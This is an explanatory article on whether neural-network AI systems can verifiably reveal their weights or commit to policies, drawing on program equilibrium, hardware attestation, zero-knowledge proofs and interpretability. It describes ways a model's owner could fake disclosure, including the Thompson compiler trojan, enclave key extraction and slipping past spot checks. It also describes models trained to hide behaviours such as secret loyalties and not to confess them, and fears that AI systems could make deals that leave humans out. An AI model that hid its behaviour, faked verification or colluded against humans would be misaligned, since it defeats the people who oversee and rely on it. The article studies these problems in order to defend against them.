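# Can neural-network AI systems verifiably reveal their code or commit to policies?

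## What one AI system must know about another before relying on its code

Open-source game theory studies strategic situations in which the players act through computer programs and can read one another's programs before anyone moves. Its central finding is that such players can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they will not. The idea dates from the 1980s, and most of the theory concerns programs short enough for a person to read in a minute. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and researchers disagree about whether the theory can apply to them. A network's owner could show one model and run another. Nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its internals. The owner may also be able to overrule the model's decisions.

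### Cooperation between programs that read each other

The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
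| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more point whatever the other player does, 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who care only about their own score therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also give the case of two charitable funds that each have a last $10,000 to give away. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar. Each counts 40,000 units of good if both pay for climate work, but only 30,000 if both clean streets. But a fund that cleans its own streets while the other pays for climate work counts 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so both end up cleaning streets. Because the money is their last, neither can reward or punish the other later, which is how people usually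 avoid this outcome.

Each fund could hand the decision to a program that first reads the other program's source code. This is a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses the move. A program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz coined in 2004, is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by switching to a different program while the others keep theirs.

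The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects, so the switcher gets at most 1. This works without goodwill or future interaction between the players. The same method can also sustain an unequal bargain in which one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, because the side that always cooperates still averages 1.8, compared with 1 if the deal fails.

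The weakness is that the two programs must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Cooperation also fails if one programmer leaves an extra space or writes the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", as Oesterheld explained in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Two funds with different causes would be unlikely to have identical software anyway.

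*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a proof. Its program FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary formal arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove from their code that a proof of P would make both cooperate, which is the conditional statement the theorem requires. It can therefore prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.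 FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the arithmetic is sound.

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which tries only proofs of up to k characters. For large enough k, two of these programs cooperate. This surprises people: when Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. The friendlier-looking mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, ends up defecting against its own copy. (Oesterheld's own alternative runs the other program instead of proving theorems about it.)

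DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify within its limit that its opponent will cooperate, a condition that matters a great deal for neural networks. It defects against an opponent made of what Critch and colleagues call "spaghetti code", even if that opponent would have cooperated.

### What counts as the code of a neural network

A neural network has surprisingly little source code. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python, and describes the rest as efficiency. A tiny entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs, runs Meta's Llama 2 chat model, but the user has to download about 7 gigabytes of weights separately. These are the 7 billion learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine what the network computes. Replacing the weights file with another of the same shape turns the same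 program into a different system.

So a player who publishes only the program discloses almost nothing, and its opponent may be unable to use the weights even if they are published too. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that this is why program equilibrium has stayed largely theoretical. They say that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation, and that it is unclear how the second network should interpret them, since weights have no readable structure and many different sets of them can represent the same behaviour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, likewise contrast opaque weights with ordinary code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. Both papers avoid the problem by having language models write short, readable programs that play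 for them, a form of delegate program.

Copy-matching is a partial exception, because two weight files can be compared byte by byte without understanding either. An owner who knows how a model treats its copies knows something useful about any opponent with the same file. But even a little further training changes the file and breaks the match, as a stray space does when programs are compared by their text. Models with identical weights can also behave differently if their operators give them different instructions, so a full disclosure would have to include those instructions and the settings under which the model runs.

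The theory assumes these problems away. Critch and colleagues say that their results hold when each side can fully see the other's true operating procedures. In their notation, every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code, and a one-line function gives each program the other's source and takes the two outputs as the moves. In practice, someone has to establish that these conditions hold, which takes three checks.

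The identity check establishes that the disclosed model is the one running. One of the charitable funds could publish a generous model and run a stingy one. Even an honest fund could be wrong about its own machine, because a compiler can insert code that appears nowhere in the source, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984.

The behaviour check examines the disclosed model to establish what it will do. The other fund already has the right file, but it still needs to know whether the model will give to climate work when it actually meets this particular opponent with real money at stake.

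The binding check establishes that the model's decision will take effect and that nobody can replace or bypass it. If the trustees can cancel the payment after seeing what the other fund did, the model's decision is only advice.

### How sure a player has to be

No real check is perfect, so one system needs to know how good a check must be before relying on another's code. The figures in this part are this reference's own calculations from the payoffs above.

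Suppose an opponent shows code that cooperates with cooperators and defects against everyone else. With probability p the code is genuine, meaning that it would pass all three checks. Otherwise the opponent defects no matter what. A player who relies on the code and cooperates can expect 3p + 0(1 − p). A player who ignores it and defects gets 1 either way, because genuine code answers defection with defection. Relying on the code therefore pays when

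p > (1 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1/3.

That is a low bar. A player could think the code more likely fake than real and still do better by cooperating.

If betrayal is disastrous, with a worst payoff of −97 instead of 0, the condition becomes 3p − 97(1 − p) > 1, so p must exceed 0.98. If each of the three checks independently has a 1% chance of error, p is about 0.97, which is high enough for the original game but too low for this one.

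The would-be cheat has a different sum to do. Say that inspection catches fake code with probability q and that the inspecting player then defects. Fake code earns 1 when caught and 4 when not, or 4 − 3q on average, while honest code earns 3. Honesty pays when

q > (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

The cheat's threshold of 1/3 assumes that inspection never condemns honest code; false alarms would raise it. This threshold doesn't depend on the victim's possible loss, so changing the victim's payoff from 0 to −97 leaves it at 1/3 but raises the trusting player's threshold to 0.98. The difference matters when some opponents cheat without calculating whether it benefits them. If half of all opponents would show fake code regardless, and inspection catches half of the fakes, then a clean inspection raises p only to 2/3. That is high enough to justify trust in the ordinary game, but far below the 0.98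 needed when the victim's payoff is −97.

Program equilibrium can thus survive on good evidence short of certainty, but how good depends on what the player stands to lose.

### Whether real AI systems could get there

The best-known public argument over this took place in August 2023, when George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes on YouTube. Hotz is a programmer who first became famous for hacking. Yudkowsky co-wrote the FairBot paper and has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. The Prisoner's Dilemma came up because Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to make deals with one another that leave humans out, an outcome he fears. Hotz expects such systems to fight each other and finds that reassuring.

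In a post the next day, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (writing as geohot) thought the crux was whether AIs will look more like formal systems or inscrutable weight matrices, and he expected them to look like matrices more or less forever. He granted that logicians had shown cooperation to be possible for the special class of programs that includes FairBot. But he could not see how practical AI agents would prove such things about each other, and was "99% sure" that two complex systems with limited time could not do it. He also objected that source code is what a negotiator least wants to hand over.

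Yudkowsky answered in the debate that superintelligent systems would have strong reasons to find a solution and would be smart enough to do so. He also doubted that they would still be inscrutable matrices, except perhaps to humans. This argument is hard to weigh because it is a forecast about what much more capable designers would invent, and he named no method.

Hotz's objections are easier to assess, and some are stronger than others. Time limits alone do not rule out cooperation, since DUPOC works with a bounded search. Trying every string in alphabetical order would be far too slow, but Critch and colleagues note that programs that happen to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Hotz is right about programs in general. Lin and colleagues point out that no procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program. But players choose what they submit, and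 one that wants to be trusted can submit a program that is easy to check. The objection about matrices is more serious, because a DUPOC program would treat a network it cannot analyse like any other spaghetti code.

How much the secrecy objection matters depends on the game. Oesterheld told Filan something similar about stock trading, where one firm's gain is roughly another's loss and nobody wants to reveal how their trading bot works. But if each of the two charitable funds will cooperate only with code that it has seen, a fund that hides its code misses out on the better outcome, so each has a reason to disclose at least the part that makes the decision. Each fund would still have to worry about an opponent who studies the code for ways to exploit it.

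Oesterheld is more optimistic than Hotz about the setting itself, and told Filan that program games can be "quite a literal direct model" of how parties who deploy AI systems might deal with each other. Someone running a charity can announce which source code manages its donations. They can also say nothing, and then none of these effects arise. Oesterheld sees a partial precedent in governments, which have constitutions and laws that others can read, and standing policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists.

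Oesterheld was more guarded about the proofs and wondered which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Filan suggested that the proof-based work is meant to model agents who have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs amount to proofs, in the hope that something like Löb's theorem still holds. Oesterheld agreed and called this a "more metaphorical" reading, in which the mathematics differs somewhat from what would actually happen.

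It is unclear how far that hope is justified. Critch and colleagues relax the proof requirement slightly with a probabilistic program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If two such programs search long enough, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 when q is 0.99. But each program still needs a strict proof about the other's probabilities. A player with only test results and a hardware certificate has weaker evidence than that, and the theorem does not cover this case.

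## Showing that the disclosed model is the one that runs

Suppose the two charitable funds exchange weights files before deciding how to spend their money. Each now has the other's file, but only the other's assurance that it will use that file to make the decision. Open-source game theory assumes that the disclosed code is the code that runs. Far more capable AI systems might find better ways both to show which code they run and to fake this evidence, and nobody knows which ability would improve faster.

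Some sceptics add that solving this problem would make the theory redundant. If every computer contained tamper-proof monitoring hardware from a third party everyone trusted, the owners would already have a very powerful way to coordinate and might not need clever programs as well. The sceptics are right that a lot has to be in place first, but monitoring alone would not make the funds cooperate. If one fund could see that the other's program always pays for climate work, it would do best by cleaning its own streets. Each fund therefore still needs a program whose choice depends on the other's.

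### What reading the source cannot reveal

Thompson's 1984 attack uses the compiler, the program that turns source code into the binary file a computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers build each new version with the previous one. Lecture notes from NYU (2025) describe how Thompson changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a flaw that the login source did not contain. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have spotted this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler put both changes back in whenever it compiled a copy of itself. He built this compiler once and then restored the original source.

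After that, every source file on the machine was clean. But the tampered binary compiled the compiler's source into another tampered compiler, and the login program's source into a flawed login program, however often people recompiled them. Inspecting the binary with another tool helps only if that tool hasn't been tampered with too. A worm that spread in 2009 used the same trick against the compiler for the Delphi language.

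Several components of a neural-network system have the role that a compiler has in ordinary software. The training pipeline turns readable code and data into weights that nobody can read, and it can leave a backdoor in them. The inference software, which loads the weights and runs the model, could load a different file, add an instruction to the prompt or replace the last word of the answer. That software in turn depends on the firmware and the chip. A fund could therefore publish its genuine weights and source code and still send out decisions that they didn't produce.

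Wheeler (2013) defends a test for this kind of tampering in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*. To check a suspect compiler A, the defender compiles A's published source with an independent compiler B. The resulting compiler's binary differs from A's, because B translates code in its own way, but it should do exactly what the source describes. The defender then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If A contains no hidden change, the result should match A bit for bit. If A does contain one, the two will differ unless B contains the same change.

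Compiler B has to be independent of A, but it can be slow, it only has to compile one program correctly, and the defender could write it. A critic in the same exchange replied that compiler engineers move between companies and try out each other's software, so two compilers may be less independent than they look, and the defender still has to trust something. Wheeler answered that an attacker now has to subvert every compiler the defender might use. His answer is the stronger one for compilers, which students write in class, but very few organisations could build a second, independent AI chip.

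The test also requires the same bits every time, which neural networks usually don't produce. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding affects the last digits, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests are arriving. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers. If one fund reran the other's model and got a different reply, it could not tell whether the cause was cheating or rounding.

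### Hashes and hardware signatures

The simplest remedy is a cryptographic commitment. A fund publishes a hash of its weights, a short value that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. Nobody knows how to find a second file with the same hash, so others can detect a later swap. Owners of large models often use a Merkle tree, hashing the file in pieces and then hashing pairs of hashes until one value remains. They can later prove something about one piece without sending the rest.

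A hash fixes the file but does not show that it is the one being run. The fund could publish the hash of a generous model, hand over the matching file and use a stingy model to make its decisions. The commitment also has to cover more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word.

Remote attestation adds a link between the file and a machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement and details such as the firmware version with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The signed statement also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so the owner cannot replay an old statement. The verifier follows a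 chain of certificates from the signing key back to the chip maker, then compares the measurement with the program it expected. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a version in which providers publish their source code and the fingerprints of the software built from it, so anyone can make the comparison. Attestation identifies a model only if the measured program also hashes the weights as it loads them and rejects the wrong file.

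This technology is already available commercially. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, compare six platforms, including NVIDIA's H100, which extends the protection to the graphics processor, where most of the model's computation runs. They warn that protecting the model does not automatically protect the memory services and tools around it. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing attested inference in November 2026, mainly to keep users' prompts private.

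The verifier has to trust the chip maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks, as Song points out. It must also trust anyone with physical access to the machine. In June 2025 *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) called for designers to count physical access among the threats. Within months, researchers demonstrated a physical attack, TEE.fail, using a device built from ordinary parts for under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With those keys they could also defeat NVIDIA's system and run AI workloads without protection. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system, which an owner already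 has. A fund with such a key could sign a statement that the generous model is loaded while running the stingy one.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that these attacks require someone to install hardware on the machine, so guarded data centres resist them better. That reassures a cloud company's customers, but in a program game the machine's owner is the one who might tamper with it. Guards help the two funds only if they work for a company that neither fund controls. They don't help against the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which uses only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. A certificate that is right nine times in ten is still good enough for the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but not where betrayal would be disastrous.

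One solution is for the two sides to check the hardware together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose this for treaties between states. Data centres would contain narrow-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both sides had inspected would run the checks without revealing either side's secrets. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. The proposal resembles Wheeler's answer, but uses rival inspectors instead of rival compilers, and it is far too expensive for two charities.

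### Proofs that tie an answer to committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the provider's machine. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) builds such a proof layer by layer.

1. The provider publishes a commitment c_W to the weights of all the layers.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and records h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, the lists of numbers that pass from each layer to the next. It publishes a commitment to each list and to the final output.
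3. For each layer i, it proves that it knows weights Wᵢ that belong to c_W, and lists hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ that match their commitments, such that hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁; Wᵢ). Here fᵢ is the layer's publicly known computation.
4. The verifier checks every proof, checks that each layer starts from the commitment where the previous one ended, and checks that the two ends of the chain match the prompt and the reply.

A provider that used other weights anywhere would have to prove a false statement or find two different lists with the same commitment. For a model with 32 layers, Wang puts the chance of the substitution going undetected at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

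The third step is only useful if checking a layer is much cheaper than recomputing it. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that many provers handle such sums with a method called sumcheck. The prover claims that

Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ) = v,

where g is a polynomial that encodes the terms and the sum runs over all 2ⁿ ways of setting each x to 0 or 1. It first sends a polynomial in one variable, g₁(X), which should equal the same sum with x₁ left open as X. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v and picks a random number r. The prover now has to show that the sum with x₁ fixed at r equals g₁(r), and this sum has half as many terms. After n rounds only one value of g is left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

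If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false polynomial almost always differs from the true one at a random point r, and the prover must then prove another false claim in the next round. For functions that do not fit this scheme, a public table lists the valid inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

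These proofs answer Thompson's objection. Song points out that such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did the work. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the provider's compiler, firmware or chip, because tampering that changes the answer also invalidates the proof. It has to trust only its own checking program, which is small enough for a test like Wheeler's.

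The usual objection to such proofs is that they take too long. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights. One pass can cover a whole reply, because a language model can process a finished text at once and give its prediction at every position. Xia and colleagues note that the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models write in. A reply of 2,000 tokens should therefore take nearer 13 minutes, plus the work of proving that each token follows from the model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of about 18 days from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), *TOPLOC*, which multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000 as if each token needed its own proof.

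Newer systems are much faster. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues still judged full proofs infeasible for machine learning in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system and compared it with FlashProve. Each system below ran on a single graphics processor.

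| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion in use per token | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

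A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and checking it takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core. But the proof costs only 6.4 cents at public prices, which is negligible compared with a $10,000 donation. Sable proofs don't keep the weights secret. This is harmless if the fund has disclosed its weights, but serious if it hasn't, because about 20,000 proofs would leak them.

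Proofs differ in how much of a model's reply they cover. By default, FlashProve proves only that one token is the model's top choice to continue a given text. That is enough if a fund's model answers with a single word. But if the model reasons before answering, its owner could write the reasoning in the model's place and still obtain a valid proof of the last word. FlashProve has an option that checks every token by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including any random choices, which it ties to a seed that the provider did not pick.

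Song instead objects that these systems prove that the wrong model ran. They avoid the rounding problem by replacing the usual arithmetic with whole numbers, and the result is not quite the model that companies serve. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version's top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. This is a drawback for a company that wants to vouch for its existing product. It matters less in a program game, where a fund can submit the whole-number version as its player, provided that everyone studies that version and not the original.

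Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and training takes many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a finished model performs on a test. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then picks test questions, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't prepare the model for those questions. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes 131 seconds. A fund could use this method to show that an auditor tested the model it disclosed, but not to show where the weights came from.

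All of these signatures and proofs depend on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard. NanoZK relies on discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could solve, while Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, an approach that Xia and colleagues call "plausibly post-quantum".

### Re-running and spot checks

A fund that holds the other's weights may not need a full proof, because it can run the model itself. Rounding can make even honest runs differ, so Karvonen and colleagues limit the differences by having both sides use the same random seed. Language models commonly choose a token by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. With a shared seed the noise is identical, so honest runs differ only where rounding changes the order of nearly tied candidates. In their tests over 98% of tokens matched. For the rest, the verifier measures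 how far the provider's token scored below its own choice. Within 300 tokens this almost perfectly separates an honest model from one whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits each. Checking is also faster than generating, since the verifier can process the whole reply at once.

Song objects that customers of a closed model don't have the weights, the hidden prompt or the seed. With full disclosure the other fund would have all three, so the method suits program games better than the commercial setting. If the disclosed model strongly favours "cooperate" and the owner reports "defect", the other fund can detect the mismatch from that one token. But if the model gives the two answers nearly equal probabilities, the owner can report either one and attribute the choice to rounding error.

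Other checks that need little computation look less suitable. TOPLOC takes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, which a verifier with the weights can compare with its own. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the disclosed model over it afterwards and get a matching fingerprint. Song's own system checks random samples of a computation in its normal arithmetic and keeps the weights secret. At its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Those settings are sensible for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but a fund would need to change only one word to cheat.

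Anchuri and colleagues also check samples. The provider commits to every internal number the model computed. The verifier picks one output at random, recomputes it from the numbers that fed into it, then picks one of those numbers and does the same, continuing back to the prompt. They first tried checking isolated numbers, but a substituted model often differed noticeably only in its late layers, so most of these checks missed the substitution. Following a whole path detected it much more reliably. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The guarantee covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the disclosed model, so it may not cover a copy of the generous model that was slightly retrained to defect in this one game.

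Their paper also describes a version with a referee, for cases where two servers run the same model and at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the referee narrows the dispute to a small step of the computation. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The two funds could act as the servers, since each has the other's weights and a strong motive to expose a false answer. They would need a referee they both accept and, as Solberg notes of such schemes in general, a computation that gives the same result every time.

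## Telling from the weights what a model will do

Suppose each charitable fund now has good evidence that the weights it holds are the ones the other fund will use. Apart from rounding effects, the weights, architecture, input and random seed together determine every word a model produces. Each fund can therefore find out how the other's model would answer a particular prompt by running that model on it.

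But there is no quick way to check general statements from the weights, such as "this model never keeps the money when the other fund gives". In ordinary code, a reader might find the line that sets the condition for defecting. A network runs every input through the same long series of multiplications, and no single number in it represents that condition. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

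*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies how hard it is to determine whether any input makes a transformer encoder produce a given output. Transformer encoders are close relatives of the networks behind language models, and "Could any message make this model defect?" is a question of the same form. The paper proves that no algorithm can always answer such questions for idealised encoders. They become answerable if the input's length is limited or if the encoder uses fixed-width arithmetic, as real computers do, but they remain hard. With fixed-width arithmetic, the time any algorithm needs grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case. These results don't rule out methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer, or networks designed to be easy to analyse.

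In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay whose latest references are from 2020, Anni Leskelä argued that advanced AI systems may remain as opaque to each other as human brains are. Progress in AI has come mostly from training larger networks, with little understanding of what makes them intelligent. Early writing on AI safety had often assumed elegant designs that a similar system could inspect. Being much more intelligent than a network might not be enough to understand it. Biologists have the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, but when Leskelä wrote they still could not explain most of what it does. People may even be better than AI systems at judging each other, because people share an evolutionary history, while two AI systems could have been trained very differently.

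Leskelä also suggested that this might not last, because a superhuman system might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild itself in a compact, readable form. It would have a motive to do so, since others would offer it deals that they would not offer a system they couldn't read. Early systems would then be bad at making credible commitments, but their successors would be good at it. This argument resembles Yudkowsky's reply to Hotz, but adds a way for systems to become readable. It works only if readable designs can compete with messy ones, which Leskelä left open. Inspecting the new code would also not reveal anything the system might have changed in its surroundings before the redesign.

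Until then, programs that cooperate only if they can prove their opponent will cooperate have trouble. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural net, "it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about ...".

### How far reading and proof reach

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a network do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concludes that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. Methods that need little computation can run on large models but give a coarse picture. Finer methods, which trace how one internal quantity affects the next, can need thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters and are impractical for the largest models.

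Researchers have misunderstood even much simpler networks. In 2023 one team explained how networks learn a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team found the explanation incomplete in 2024, and in 2025 a third found both accounts incomplete. So a fund that searches the other's model for a mechanism of deception and finds none has learned little, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, if the search covered 30% of the computation, the mechanism could be in the other 70%.

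Many of these tools train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the model, and people then interpret that network's "features", which have labels such as "pathogen", rather than the model itself. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences while keeping their meaning and checked whether the 20 strongest features stayed the same. They tested five model families, none with more than about 2 billion parameters. After a full rephrasing, the average overlap was between 0.13 and 0.54, where 1 means the same features and 0 means none in common. In one example, features about workplace culture replaced features about cultivating a pathogen. The tools may not be the only cause of these changes, since one underlying model's next-word prediction also changed for 21% of single-word rewordings.

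Ladner and Althoff also give the first formal guarantees for such tools. For every combination of synonyms in a sentence, they can prove a limit on how much the stand-in differs from the part it replaces. They have to do this one layer at a time because the proof methods do not yet scale to even a small whole model.

Proof reaches much larger models when the question is narrower. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply to one prompt has a certain property. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method explores the likeliest branches first. Let S be the total probability of the finished replies that have the property, and U the total for branches still unresolved.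 The true probability P then satisfies

S ≤ P ≤ S + U.

This takes about two minutes per prompt on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but only for replies of up to 32 tokens. In a test on writing secure code, the bounds left 120 to 161 of 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

A fund could use this if the other fund's model answers with one word, because a single pass then gives the exact probability of "cooperate". If the model reasons for a thousand words first, the tree of possible outputs is far too large to compute. Reading a sample of the reasoning is not a safe substitute. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where two models had drafted secure code in their reasoning. The final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for the other.

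Without a proof, a fund can audit the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI auditor questioned each model, then listed ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals helped less.

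Both rates are above the one-third threshold for deterring cheats in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, although an auditor with ten guesses will usually raise several false alarms. In the high-stakes game, if half of all opponents cheat regardless, inspection has to catch about 98% of them before a clean result justifies trust. The auditor in these tests was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

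### Running the opponent instead

A player in a program game only needs to know what the other model will do against the program the player submits, not what it would do against every possible opponent. The player has both programs, so it can run the model on that input and see.

If each program runs the other before deciding, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's solution, which he restates in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), is a program called the ε-grounded Fair Bot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise it runs that program and copies the result.

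When two copies meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so they all cooperate.

To see why cheating doesn't pay, take an opponent that cooperates with probability c. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability d = ε + (1 − ε)c. In the payoff table used earlier, a player gains 3 points when the other side cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating itself, so the opponent earns

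1 + 3d − c = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This rises with c as long as ε is below 2/3. At ε = 0.01 an opponent that always defects earns 1.03, and one that always cooperates earns 3.

A larger ε shortens the chain but increases the loss to defectors. The last column assumes that a betrayed player loses 97 points, as in the high-stakes game.

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Constant defector earns | The program earns against it | The same, if betrayal is disastrous |
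|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | −8.80 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.75 | −23.50 |

How much this matters depends on what is being run. If both funds submit only the short program, 100 runs take almost no time. If the opponent is a network that never simulates anyone, one run is enough. The delay is longest when a large model both does its own reasoning and simulates its opponent. If it reasons for a minute each time, a chain of 100 takes an hour and 40 minutes, which would be acceptable for two charities but too slow for a trading firm.

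Cooper and colleagues favour simulation over proof partly because simulation works on programs that nobody can interpret. Oesterheld proved that his simulation-based program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other, so the funds need not agree on a method beforehand.

The simple version fails with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the simulations multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same public sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many levels of simulation remain. Each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so the simulations must eventually stop. They proved that without shared random numbers, no program based on simulation can sustain every outcome that is possible in program games generally.

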